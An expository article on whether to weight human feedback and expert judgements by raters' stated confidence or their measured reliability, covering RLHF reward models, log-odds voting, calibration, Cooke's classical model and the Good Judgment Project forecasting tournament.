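# Weighting human feedback by raters' stated confidence or by their measured reliability

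## The two kinds of weight and what each one measures

When several people judge the same thing, such as doctors reading one scan or referees scoring one paper, they may disagree, and whoever combines their judgements must decide how much each one counts. Equal weighting is the baseline that other methods must beat. One alternative gives more weight to raters who say they are more confident, and another gives more to raters who have been right more often. The same choice arises in training AI systems, where companies pay many people to compare a system's answers and use the comparisons to shape its behaviour.

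### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the developers of a language model (a system that writes text in reply to a prompt) collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer.

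A reward model learns from many choices like this to give each answer a score. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, then train the original language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but relies on the same formula for how people choose.

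That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The chance of preferring A to B rises with the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being the one the rater prefers. A lead of 1 point raises the probability for the higher-scored answer to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, and training minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. When the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the comparison barely changes the scores, but when it scores that answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13 and training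 pushes the scores strongly toward the rater's choice.

That average does not identify the rater. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, points out that the standard loss drops the index for who made each judgement, and Liu and colleagues add that the formula treats every rater as following the same probability model. A comparison from someone who follows South African politics counts the same as one from someone who is guessing, although a rater who labels a thousand pairs has more total influence than one who labels ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that even equal weighting is a choice, because the sampling scheme and the loss together form a rule for combining people, so pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference".

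To use a different rule, a developer could multiply each comparison's term in the loss by a weight. A comparison with weight 2 would then count like two identical comparisons, but it is hard to know what weight each comparison should get.

### Where a weight could come from

The easiest way to get a weight is to ask the rater. *Stated confidence* is how sure a rater says they are of one particular judgement, such as "80% sure that the second answer is better". *Self-rated expertise* is how much a rater says they know about a subject. They give this rating once, and it applies to many judgements.

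A *track record* is a rater's past accuracy, scored against answers or outcomes known independently of the raters. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, mention multiple-choice exams and predictions of the next day's gold price as cases where anyone could compile a track record. In labelling work, the usual method is to mix in gold questions, which have known answers and are used only to score the raters.

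Often nobody has the answers, and a rater's accuracy has to be estimated from how their judgements fit those of other raters. This is *agreement-based reliability*, and it can work even though it sounds circular. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a theorem on marking a true-false exam without an answer key. It states that the amount by which a person's rate of agreement with the majority exceeds one half is proportional to the amount by which their accuracy exceeds one half. Suppose the majority is right 90% of the time, and ignore the rater's own small part in forming it. A rater with 80% accuracy agrees with the majority when both are right (0.8 × 0.9) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1), for a total of 74% of the time. A rater with 60% accuracy agrees 58% of the time, so the better rater ranks higher. But if the majority is right only 40%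 of the time, the better rater agrees with it on 44% of questions and the weaker one on 48%, and the ranking is reversed. A track record does not have this problem, which is a good reason to distinguish the two measures even though "measured reliability" is a convenient name for both.

Measured reliability usually describes a person's work overall or on one subject, while stated confidence can change from one judgement to the next. A rater with an excellent record still guesses now and then, and the record doesn't show which judgements were guesses. Two raters may both say "80%" when only one of them is correct in 80% of such cases, and their stated confidence doesn't show which one.

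Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking), calculated how much information a rater's accuracy record can leave out. Take three raters who are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Any weighting based on their records alone treats them equally, and a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Suppose each rater knows the answer to 40% of the questions, flips a coin on the rest, and reports honestly which is which. Each is still right 70% of the time, but the group can now follow any rater who knows the answer. It has to guess only when all three are guessing, which happens on 0.6³ = 21.6% of questions, and half of those guesses are right. Group accuracy rises to 89.2%. That is an upper limit, and few people's judgments divide so neatly into knowing and guessing.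 With the bell-curve noise that psychologists usually assume, group accuracy was 82%, a gain of under four points over the majority vote.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence reports can be judged on their calibration and their discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right at that level of confidence. *Discrimination* is how well a rater's confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. Two imaginary raters, each with 70 right judgements out of 100, show that a rater can do well on one and badly on the other.

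| Rater | Stated confidence | Judgements at that level | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Rater 2 | 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Rater 2 | 80% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Rater 1 has perfect calibration but no discrimination. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives a similar example of someone who believed they had matched 75% of names to faces and did match 75%. That overall estimate is accurate, but it doesn't show which pairs were wrong. Rater 2 is badly overconfident, with average confidence of 87.5% and accuracy of 70%, but she does have some discrimination. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* computes discrimination as average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. The difference is about 7 points for Rater 2 (89.6% minus 82.5%) and zero for Rater 1.

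Anyone who had this table would get more from Rater 2. Her judgments are right 90% of the time when she states 95% confidence. When she states 80%, they are right only half the time and can safely be discarded. Her poor calibration does little harm, because the table gives her actual accuracy at each confidence level. This correction doesn't help with Rater 1, because he states the same confidence for every judgment, including his 30 mistakes.

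Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy blur this distinction, because a general tendency to sound sure or unsure also affects the correlation. They also identify a limit of one-off self-ratings that applies directly to self-rated expertise. If someone rates their own memory highly and then performs badly, they may dislike admitting to a poor memory, or they may have no insight into it. Researchers can separate these explanations using confidence ratings on each of many judgements, but not from a single self-rating.

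### The log-odds rule

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that they are equally likely before anyone votes. A rater votes for A, and the chance that this vote is right is p. If A is the right answer, the probability of seeing such a vote was p. If B is the right answer, it was 1 − p. The vote therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p). A vote for B divides the odds by the corresponding ratio for whoever cast it. As long as the raters err independently, these factors simply multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each vote then carries a weight of

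w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the group should choose whichever answer has the larger total. No other way of combining the votes is right more often, because this one always picks the answer that is more probable given all the votes. Shapley and Grofman state the result as a theorem, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that statisticians know the same procedure as naive Bayes.

With natural logarithms, a vote that is right half the time gets a weight of 0. At 60% the weight is 0.41, at 90% it is 2.20 and at 99% it is 4.60. Below 50% the weight is negative, because the opposite of the person's vote is more likely to be right. At 100% the weight is infinite, so a single claim of total certainty would override all the other votes.

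Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. All three are right 32.4% of the time, the best rater and exactly one other are right 43.2% of the time, and the two weaker raters are right and the best is wrong 3.6% of the time. A majority vote is therefore right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than following the best rater alone. The log-odds rule follows the best rater, whose weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two's combined weight of 0.81, so the group is right 90% of the time.

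Weaker raters can still help, though. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Majority voting reaches 87.7% and one of the best members alone reaches 90%, but the weighted vote reaches 92.7%. The two experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. In another of their examples, a group with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 should simply follow its best member. If the first person's accuracy rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a plain majority vote. So among raters of roughly similar ability, equal weighting may be the best rule even if the weights could be estimated without error.

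### Correcting confidence by the record

The p in the formula is the chance that *this vote* is right, and the derivation doesn't depend on how p is obtained. A rater's track record gives one p for all their votes, while stated confidence gives a new p for each vote, which would be better if the reports were accurate.

The three raters in the earlier example have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. On one question, the best rater chooses A and says she is 60% sure, while the two weaker raters choose B and each say they are 95% sure. On past questions, each weaker rater was right 65% of the time when claiming to be 95% sure, and the best rater was right 85% of the time when she said she was 60% sure.

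| Source of p | Total weight for A | Total weight for B | Verdict | Implied chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's overall track record | 2.20 | 0.81 | A | 80% |
| Raw stated confidence | 0.41 | 5.89 | B | 99.6% |
| Stated confidence, corrected by each rater's record | 1.73 | 1.24 | A | 62% |

In such cases, the raw reports produce near-certainty in an answer that is right 38% of the time. Across all the questions on which the three raters give these levels of confidence, the two weaker raters decide the answer whenever they agree if the weights are raw. This is equivalent to majority voting, which is right 80.9% of the time. With corrected weights, the best rater decides and is right 85% of the time.

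Here the overall track record and the corrected confidence lead to the same verdict, but the corrected confidence gives a more realistic 62% in place of 80%. It could also have changed the verdict. If the best rater's claims of 60% had proved right only 70% of the time, the corrected totals would have favoured B, while her overall record would still have favoured A. The totals would have differed because her doubt would have marked this as one of the questions on which she is weak.

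Meyen and colleagues make the same substitution when they measure metacognition, replacing each level of stated confidence with the share of right answers at that level. This takes more data than a single accuracy figure, because each level needs its own set of scored answers. It also requires people's confidence habits to hold steady, which the evidence partly supports. *Metacognition and self-concept* describes strong evidence that some people are systematically more overconfident than others, whatever their performance. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared people's average confidence across four kinds of task, including visual perception and memory, and found modest correlations, mostly between 0.21 and 0.39. A correction learned from one kind of judgement will therefore probably transfer poorly to another.

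Raters of AI answers also have stable habits in how they use a scale. Raj studied 1,394 PRISM participants who had scored answers from 0 to 100. Some kept their scores within a narrow range, while others spread them out. Adjusting for each person's habits, estimated from a portion of their ratings, cut the error in predicting their remaining ratings by 8.58% compared with a single adjustment for everybody. The participants were scoring quality, not reporting confidence, so the parallel is loose. The adjustment did not change the accuracy of rankings within pairs of answers, because stretching or shifting a person's scores does not reorder them.

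A more awkward problem is that stated confidence varies with people's background and situation. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* lists findings that reported confidence differs by profession, gender and culture, and that members of a group raise theirs to have more influence on its decision. Weighting feedback by stated confidence gives raters the same reason to raise it, so corrections estimated before they learned of the scheme might not hold afterwards.

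Raw confidence can work well as a weight in the right setting. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021), 21 students in groups of three watched rapid streams of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. Applying the log-odds rule to their own confidence gave the correct decision in 76.2% of trials, against 66.7% for majority voting. But the researchers had chosen a task on which earlier work had found people to be well calibrated, and had designed half of the scenarios so that the two rules should disagree. The experiment is good evidence that the rule works when confidence is well calibrated, but a gap this large should not be expected elsewhere.

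### Independent errors and a right answer

Multiplying the odds is valid only if, given the right answer, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. Meyen and colleagues describe several radiologists who read the same X-ray. A poor image misleads them all, and in the worst case their many opinions contain no more information than one. If the two weaker raters in the example above had relied on the same mistaken web page and always erred together, their votes for B should get a combined weight of 0.62 instead of 1.24, which would raise the chance that A is right from 62% to 75%. This dependence creates a further problem when reliability is measured by agreement, because raters who share a source also agree with one another and so look accurate.

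Shapley and Grofman give a stranger example of dependence, in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and each of the others is right with some fixed high probability. If that probability is 90%, majority voting succeeds 81% of the time. But a unanimous vote must be wrong, so a better rule is to follow the majority when the vote splits and reject it when everyone agrees. This rule succeeds 82% of the time, and no set of weights can reproduce it. For ordinary use, they suggest grouping people whose errors are correlated into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting the blocs.

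The formula also needs a right answer, because otherwise the probability that a vote is right is undefined. The question about the South African president has one, but many prompts don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, since two reasonable annotators may disagree. For such cases, Shapley and Grofman define the correct choice as the one an infinitely large electorate would choose by majority. This definition suits a reward model fairly well because, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), training on pooled comparisons fits scores whose probabilities approximate those of a whole population of raters. But a rater's accuracy then means how often they agree with that population, so an unusual taste counts as a mistake.

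## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by test questions

Governments and companies sometimes need a number that nobody can measure in time, such as how far melting ice will raise the sea or how often old gas pipes will fail. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting such estimates from specialists and combining them. One of its best-known methods is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It weights experts by how well they answer test questions during the study.

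### From quantiles to a weight

The experts answer target questions, which are the purpose of the study, and calibration questions, which are gold questions from the same field. Sometimes the analyst learns the answers to the calibration questions only after the experts have responded. In the 2019 study *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the experts estimated future food prices, and a facilitator wrote calibration questions about past price changes. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give this calibration question from a study of food-borne illness: of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016, how many were positive for Salmonella?

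An expert usually answers with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Someone who answers 50, 180 and 600 to the beef question thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 50, a 50% chance that it is below 180 and a 95% chance that it is below 600. They are therefore 90% confident that it lies between 50 and 600, and a narrower range would be a bolder claim.

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, the true values should fall into the bins in roughly those proportions. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well they do. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. With N calibration questions, and shares s₁ to s₄ of the true values in the four bins, the test statistic is

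T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

T is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The accuracy score, C, is the probability that an expert with perfectly realistic quantiles would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. C tests calibration, not how close the expert's medians came to the truth. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, point out that an expert whose median was exactly right on nine of ten questions could fail, because the scoring convention puts all nine true values in the same bin.

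Very wide ranges can earn a good accuracy score while telling nobody much, so the model also scores *informativeness*. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% on each side. If the expert's bins cover shares r₁ to r₄ of that range, the score for the question is

I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

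Narrower middle bins give a higher score. The expert's weight combines C with the average of I over all the calibration questions:

weight ∝ C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. To choose the cut-off α, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting group forecast as if it came from one more expert, and keeps the value that gives the highest C × I.

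In this example, two imaginary experts answer ten calibration questions with true values of 12, 33, 42, 44, 47, 53, 58, 66, 71 and 88. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert repeats the same three quantiles for every question, the background range is always 0 to 100, and there is no cut-off.

| Expert | Quantiles | True values in each bin | C | I | C × I | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
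| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 92% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.016 | 8% |

Expert B's intervals are a third as wide as Expert A's, which makes her about five times as informative. But her 90% confidence intervals contained the truth only half the time, so her accuracy score is about one-sixtieth of Expert A's. A common cut-off of 0.05 would exclude her.

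But the accuracy score is very sensitive to single answers. If one true value had been 59 instead of 66, Expert B would have had one more hit, her C would have been 0.10, and her share of the weight would have risen from 8% to 38%. Hemming and colleagues saw similar jumps with real experts on 13 questions, where one extra miss separated a score of 0.93 from one of 0.53.

The classical model tests experts' stated confidence before using it but doesn't correct it. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, avoid the word "calibration" for the accuracy score because engineers might think the analyst adjusts the experts' judgements as they would adjust an instrument. Expert B's intervals stay as narrow as she made them but count for less. Confidence in a single judgement can still affect the weights. In the version analysts use most often,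 an expert's informativeness on the particular question replaces their average informativeness in the weight, so an expert who gives an unusually narrow range gains influence on that question. The amount of influence also depends on the expert's accuracy score from the test questions.

Down-weighting a poorly calibrated expert can waste information that correcting the expert's forecasts would keep. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, describes two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, spread evenly over ten levels from 5% to 95%. It rains on 5% of the days the first forecaster rated at 5%, on 15% of those she rated at 15%, and so on. It never rains on days the second forecaster rated below 50%, and it always rains on the others. A standard quadratic score favours the second forecaster, by 0.835 to 0.665, and Cooke uses this to argue that such scores do not reward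 statistical accuracy. But the second forecaster's probabilities separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, so anyone who had his record could use them to predict rain without error.

### How well performance weights have worked

By 2006, analysts had completed 45 studies using the classical model, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount that result. Analysts compared the weights using the same measure that had determined the performance weights, the product of accuracy and informativeness, and they calculated it on the same questions.

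Colson and Cooke then collected 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to invasive carp, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. On the questions that set the weights, performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in all but one study, typically 3.4 times as high. Those figures have the same two weaknesses. The experts' individual scores are more informative. In *Expert Elicitation* (2018), Colson and Cooke report that under a third of the experts were statistically accurate. In a typical panel, the best expert's accuracy score was hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

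For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke split the calibration questions. In a study with ten questions, they used eight to set the weights and two to score the result, and repeated this for all 45 possible splits. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and performance weights did better in 42.

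On questions not used to set the weights, performance-weighted forecasts had a lower average accuracy score than equally weighted ones, 0.43 against 0.54. They still scored higher on the combined measure because they were more informative. Doubling informativeness roughly halves the width of a 90% interval. Someone who mainly worries that the true value will fall outside the interval might reasonably prefer equal weights.

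Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the group's median fell from the truth, which the weights are not designed to improve. They used the plain average of the experts' medians as a benchmark. With the benchmark's typical error scaled to 100, the median of an equally weighted pool of the experts' distributions had an error of 68, and that of a performance-weighted pool had an error of 61. They report these as improvements of 46% and 65%, because the plain average's error was 1.46 and 1.65 times as large. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and averaging whole distributions. Performance weights removed about 12% of the remaining error.

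The beef question shows why pooling distributions can help so much. The true number was 200. The medians of both pools were close to that, but the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, since a few very high guesses can raise an average a lot.

Differences between experts on a short test could be due to luck. To check, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each calibration question among the members of a panel, creating imaginary experts with a mixture of everyone's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times for each study. If the real experts had differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

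This is good evidence that most panels contain differences in skill that last for at least one session. But ten questions may measure those differences too poorly for the weights to help, so Cooke and colleagues are wrong to treat it as evidence against equal weighting.

Hemming and colleagues tried the model on 58 experts, in eight groups, who had predicted events on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's accuracy score was about the same with performance weights as with equal weights, and the best versions of these performance weights narrowed the intervals by about a tenth of the background range. This modest gain may be overstated, because the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

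### Self-ratings, peer ratings and status

Good calibration questions take time to write. Asking experts how much they know is quicker, and some analysts still do that. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) combines security specialists' estimates of how well protective measures work, multiplying each response by the specialist's self-rated expertise. The paper acknowledges that this arithmetic is not valid for ratings on an ordinal scale and calls it a practical compromise.

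In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether such ratings predict accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and everyone else would do on the test questions. Participants then estimated five to ten facts, discussed the answers and estimated again.

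The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings had a correlation of 0.85, and the two were close even in workshops where most people had only heard one another's one-minute introductions. But peer ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative number means higher-rated people were closer to the truth. None of them was statistically significant.

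The workshops were small, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, and their average was about −0.2, so reputation may carry a little information. Self-ratings followed peer ratings so closely that they were probably not a much better guide. Discussion helped more, improving average accuracy in every workshop.

Similarly, in the Great Barrier Reef exercise, some individuals did better than their group's combined estimate, but Hemming and colleagues found that experience, peer recommendation and self-rating did not predict which ones would. An earlier analysis of 76 participants, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found no clear differences by title, age or type of employer. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who had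 not.

Weighting experts by citations has worked a little better. In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) tested social network weights based on citations. These beat equal weights in most of the studies they examined, but the resulting forecasts sometimes had unacceptably low statistical accuracy. Citations may be worth trying when nobody can write calibration questions, but they don't show whether an expert's stated uncertainty is realistic.

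### The dispute over the evidence

The answers to target questions rarely become available, so nearly all the evidence comes from calibration questions, and the critics have questioned how to use them. Colson and Cooke recount the early exchanges. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, used the rest to set the weights, and then predicted the answer to the omitted question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant when they expanded to 40 studies in 2009.

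Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it favours experts who got the missing question wrong. In his example, two experts put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both fit the data equally well, so each gets half the weight and the group's probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second. The group's probability of tails then falls to 0.32, so it does badly on the missing tail. Leaving out a head lowers the group's probability of heads to 0.32 in the same way.

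The example relies on a run with exactly as many heads as tails. Across all the runs a fair coin could produce, a missing toss is independent of the others, and the bias averages out if the total score is the sum of the scores for each toss. Cooke's objection applies more strongly to the classical model's accuracy score, which is calculated from a whole set of answers together.

He also ran a different test on 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each. He split each study's questions into halves and used each half to set weights that were then tested on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke also found large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and earlier published results for the same database. Together with the later tests on 49 studies, these findings make it hard to maintain that performance weights have no advantage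 by the model's own measure.

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Bolger and Rowe raised the more basic problem that the weights are themselves uncertain, an uncertainty that equal weighting avoids. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their argument that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), stating in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will settle whether weighting is useful.

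Both sides have a point. Ten questions can often identify an expert like Expert B, whose 90% intervals miss the true value half the time, and the public data contain many such experts. But weights are also meant to rank fairly good experts against each other, and ten questions cannot do that reliably.

Related calibration questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Calleo examined a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 calibration questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge in attacks would push many of the true values above every expert's medians at once, so even a well-calibrated expert could fail the test. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones, although the estimate depends on how the analyst models the dependence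 between questions.

This may also mean that experts are less overconfident than the database suggests. Calleo calculated that 75% of 453 experts in 45 published studies had accuracy scores below 0.05. If the questions in each study counted as only half as many, the figure would fall to 53%.

Performance on calibration questions must also carry over to the target questions. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, lists this among the method's assumptions. Splitting the calibration questions into two parts can't test this assumption, because both parts come from the same set. An expert who knows past food prices well may still predict the effects of an unprecedented trade policy poorly.

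### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Suppose a rater gives answers that are either right or wrong, is right 70% of the time, and answers 20 gold questions. The standard error of the resulting score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, so the rater could easily score 60% or 80%. Under the log-odds rule, a score of 60% gives a weight of 0.41 and a score of 80% gives a weight of 1.39, so two equally good raters could easily get weights that differ by more than a factor of three.

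Suppose three such raters happen to score 80%, 60% and 60%. The first rater's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two, so the group always follows her and is right 70% of the time. A simple majority vote would have been right 78.4% of the time. If the scores had matched the raters' true accuracies, the weights would have raised the group's accuracy from 74.4% to 80%. That gain of 5.6 percentage points is smaller than the 8.4 points lost when the differences in score were due to luck.

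A perfect score is a bigger problem because the formula would give the rater an infinite weight. A rater with a true accuracy of 90% has a 12% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly.

One remedy is to move each score toward the average before calculating the weights. If raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.10, the same as the standard error, the best estimate is roughly halfway between a rater's score and the average. With an average of 70%, the three scores become 75%, 65% and 65%. The two lower-scoring raters can now outvote the first, so the result is the same as a majority vote. More questions also help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many.

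The classical model's weights are also sensitive to noise, and its optimized cut-off can make them more so. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. They recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%. The method may still do well on average, but an individual expert's weight in any one study is not very reliable.

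Calleo's simulations suggest that less extreme weights work better. Eight simulated experts of varying quality answered 20 calibration questions, and Calleo then scored the group's forecasts on 40 new questions. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced a standard measure of forecast error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimized cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the results ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. Colson and Cooke found that the optimized cut-off improved scores on the same questions that set the weights, but fitting to noise would also be expected to improve those scores.

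Weighting is more useful when the experts differ widely in ability. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used language models as the experts. Each model gave a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, and its weight depended on the average log probability it had given the right option on test questions. This method borrows Cooke's idea but replaces his scoring formula. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects, the weights raised the combined accuracy of three strong models from 86.0% under equal averaging to 88.0%. With seven models of more varied ability, they raised it from 83.8% to 87.8%. But the best of those seven reached 88.0% alone, so the weights mostly undid the harm from including weaker models.

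Zheng and Zhang also compared separate weights for each subject with a single overall weight for each model. With five test questions per subject, the single weights scored higher (86.5% versus 85.9%). With fifty, the separate weights scored higher (87.4% versus 86.8%). More specific weights can capture more specific skills, but each one is based on fewer questions.

In the 49 studies of human experts, the quality of the best expert mattered most. Performance weights typically achieved 2.1 times the combined score of equal weights on new questions when that expert had an accuracy score above 0.5, and 1.2 times when nobody on the panel scored that high.

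## The Good Judgment Project: past accuracy and self-rated expertise in forecasting

Cooke's method needs test questions because the answers to most target questions arrive too late to be useful. Political forecasts are easier to check because the outcome, such as whether a treaty passed or a leader fell, is usually known within months. Forecasters can therefore build a track record on the kind of question people want answered. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament to find the best ways of collecting and combining such forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. It asked thousands of volunteers how likely each event was and how much they knew about the subject, then checked their forecasts against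 the outcomes.

### The tournament and its scores

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) describes the project's first year, when it randomly assigned more than 2,000 participants to one of four ways of working. Some forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see others' predictions, and some traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast. The rest worked online in teams of 15 to 20 and explained their reasoning to one another. Typical questions were whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expanded bailout fund before November 2011 (they did) and whether Japan's Nikkei share index would end that September at 9,500 or higher (it ended near 8,700). Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed.

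The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability given to the event − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some of the project's papers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these scores. A forecaster's score on a question is the average over the days it was open.

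Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. Weighting feedback by stated confidence, however, rewards exaggeration, because raters get more weight by claiming to be more certain.

### Asking forecasters how much they know

For each question, forecasters also rated their own expertise from 1 (not at all expert) to 5 (extremely expert). These ratings were more specific than a general self-assessment, but they described knowledge of a topic, not confidence in a particular probability. In *Probability aggregation in time-series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) analysed 166 questions from the first two years and found that only about 10% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

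There was good reason to expect the ratings to help, because a probability alone doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Ungar and colleagues divide uncertainty into what everyone shares and what comes from personal ignorance. For example, specialists can't predict exchange rates much better than an ordinary reader of the *Wall Street Journal*, but somebody knows who will win a rigged election in an obscure country. A forecast of 50% might come from a person who has studied a race closely and found it even, or from a person who has never heard of the candidates. The informed forecast should pull the group toward the middle, and the group should ignore the uninformed one.

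Ungar and colleagues describe the benefit of using self-rated expertise to improve forecasts as "marginal" and give no figure for it. They found that people had some idea of when they knew little, but were poor at judging their knowledge relative to the rest of the group. This is a serious weakness because weighting depends on how forecasters compare with one another.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared how 404 of the project's forecasters rated their own expertise with how accurate they were, and found a correlation of 0.00. Some forecasters consistently claimed more expertise than others, with a correlation of 0.97 between their ratings on one half of their questions and the other half.

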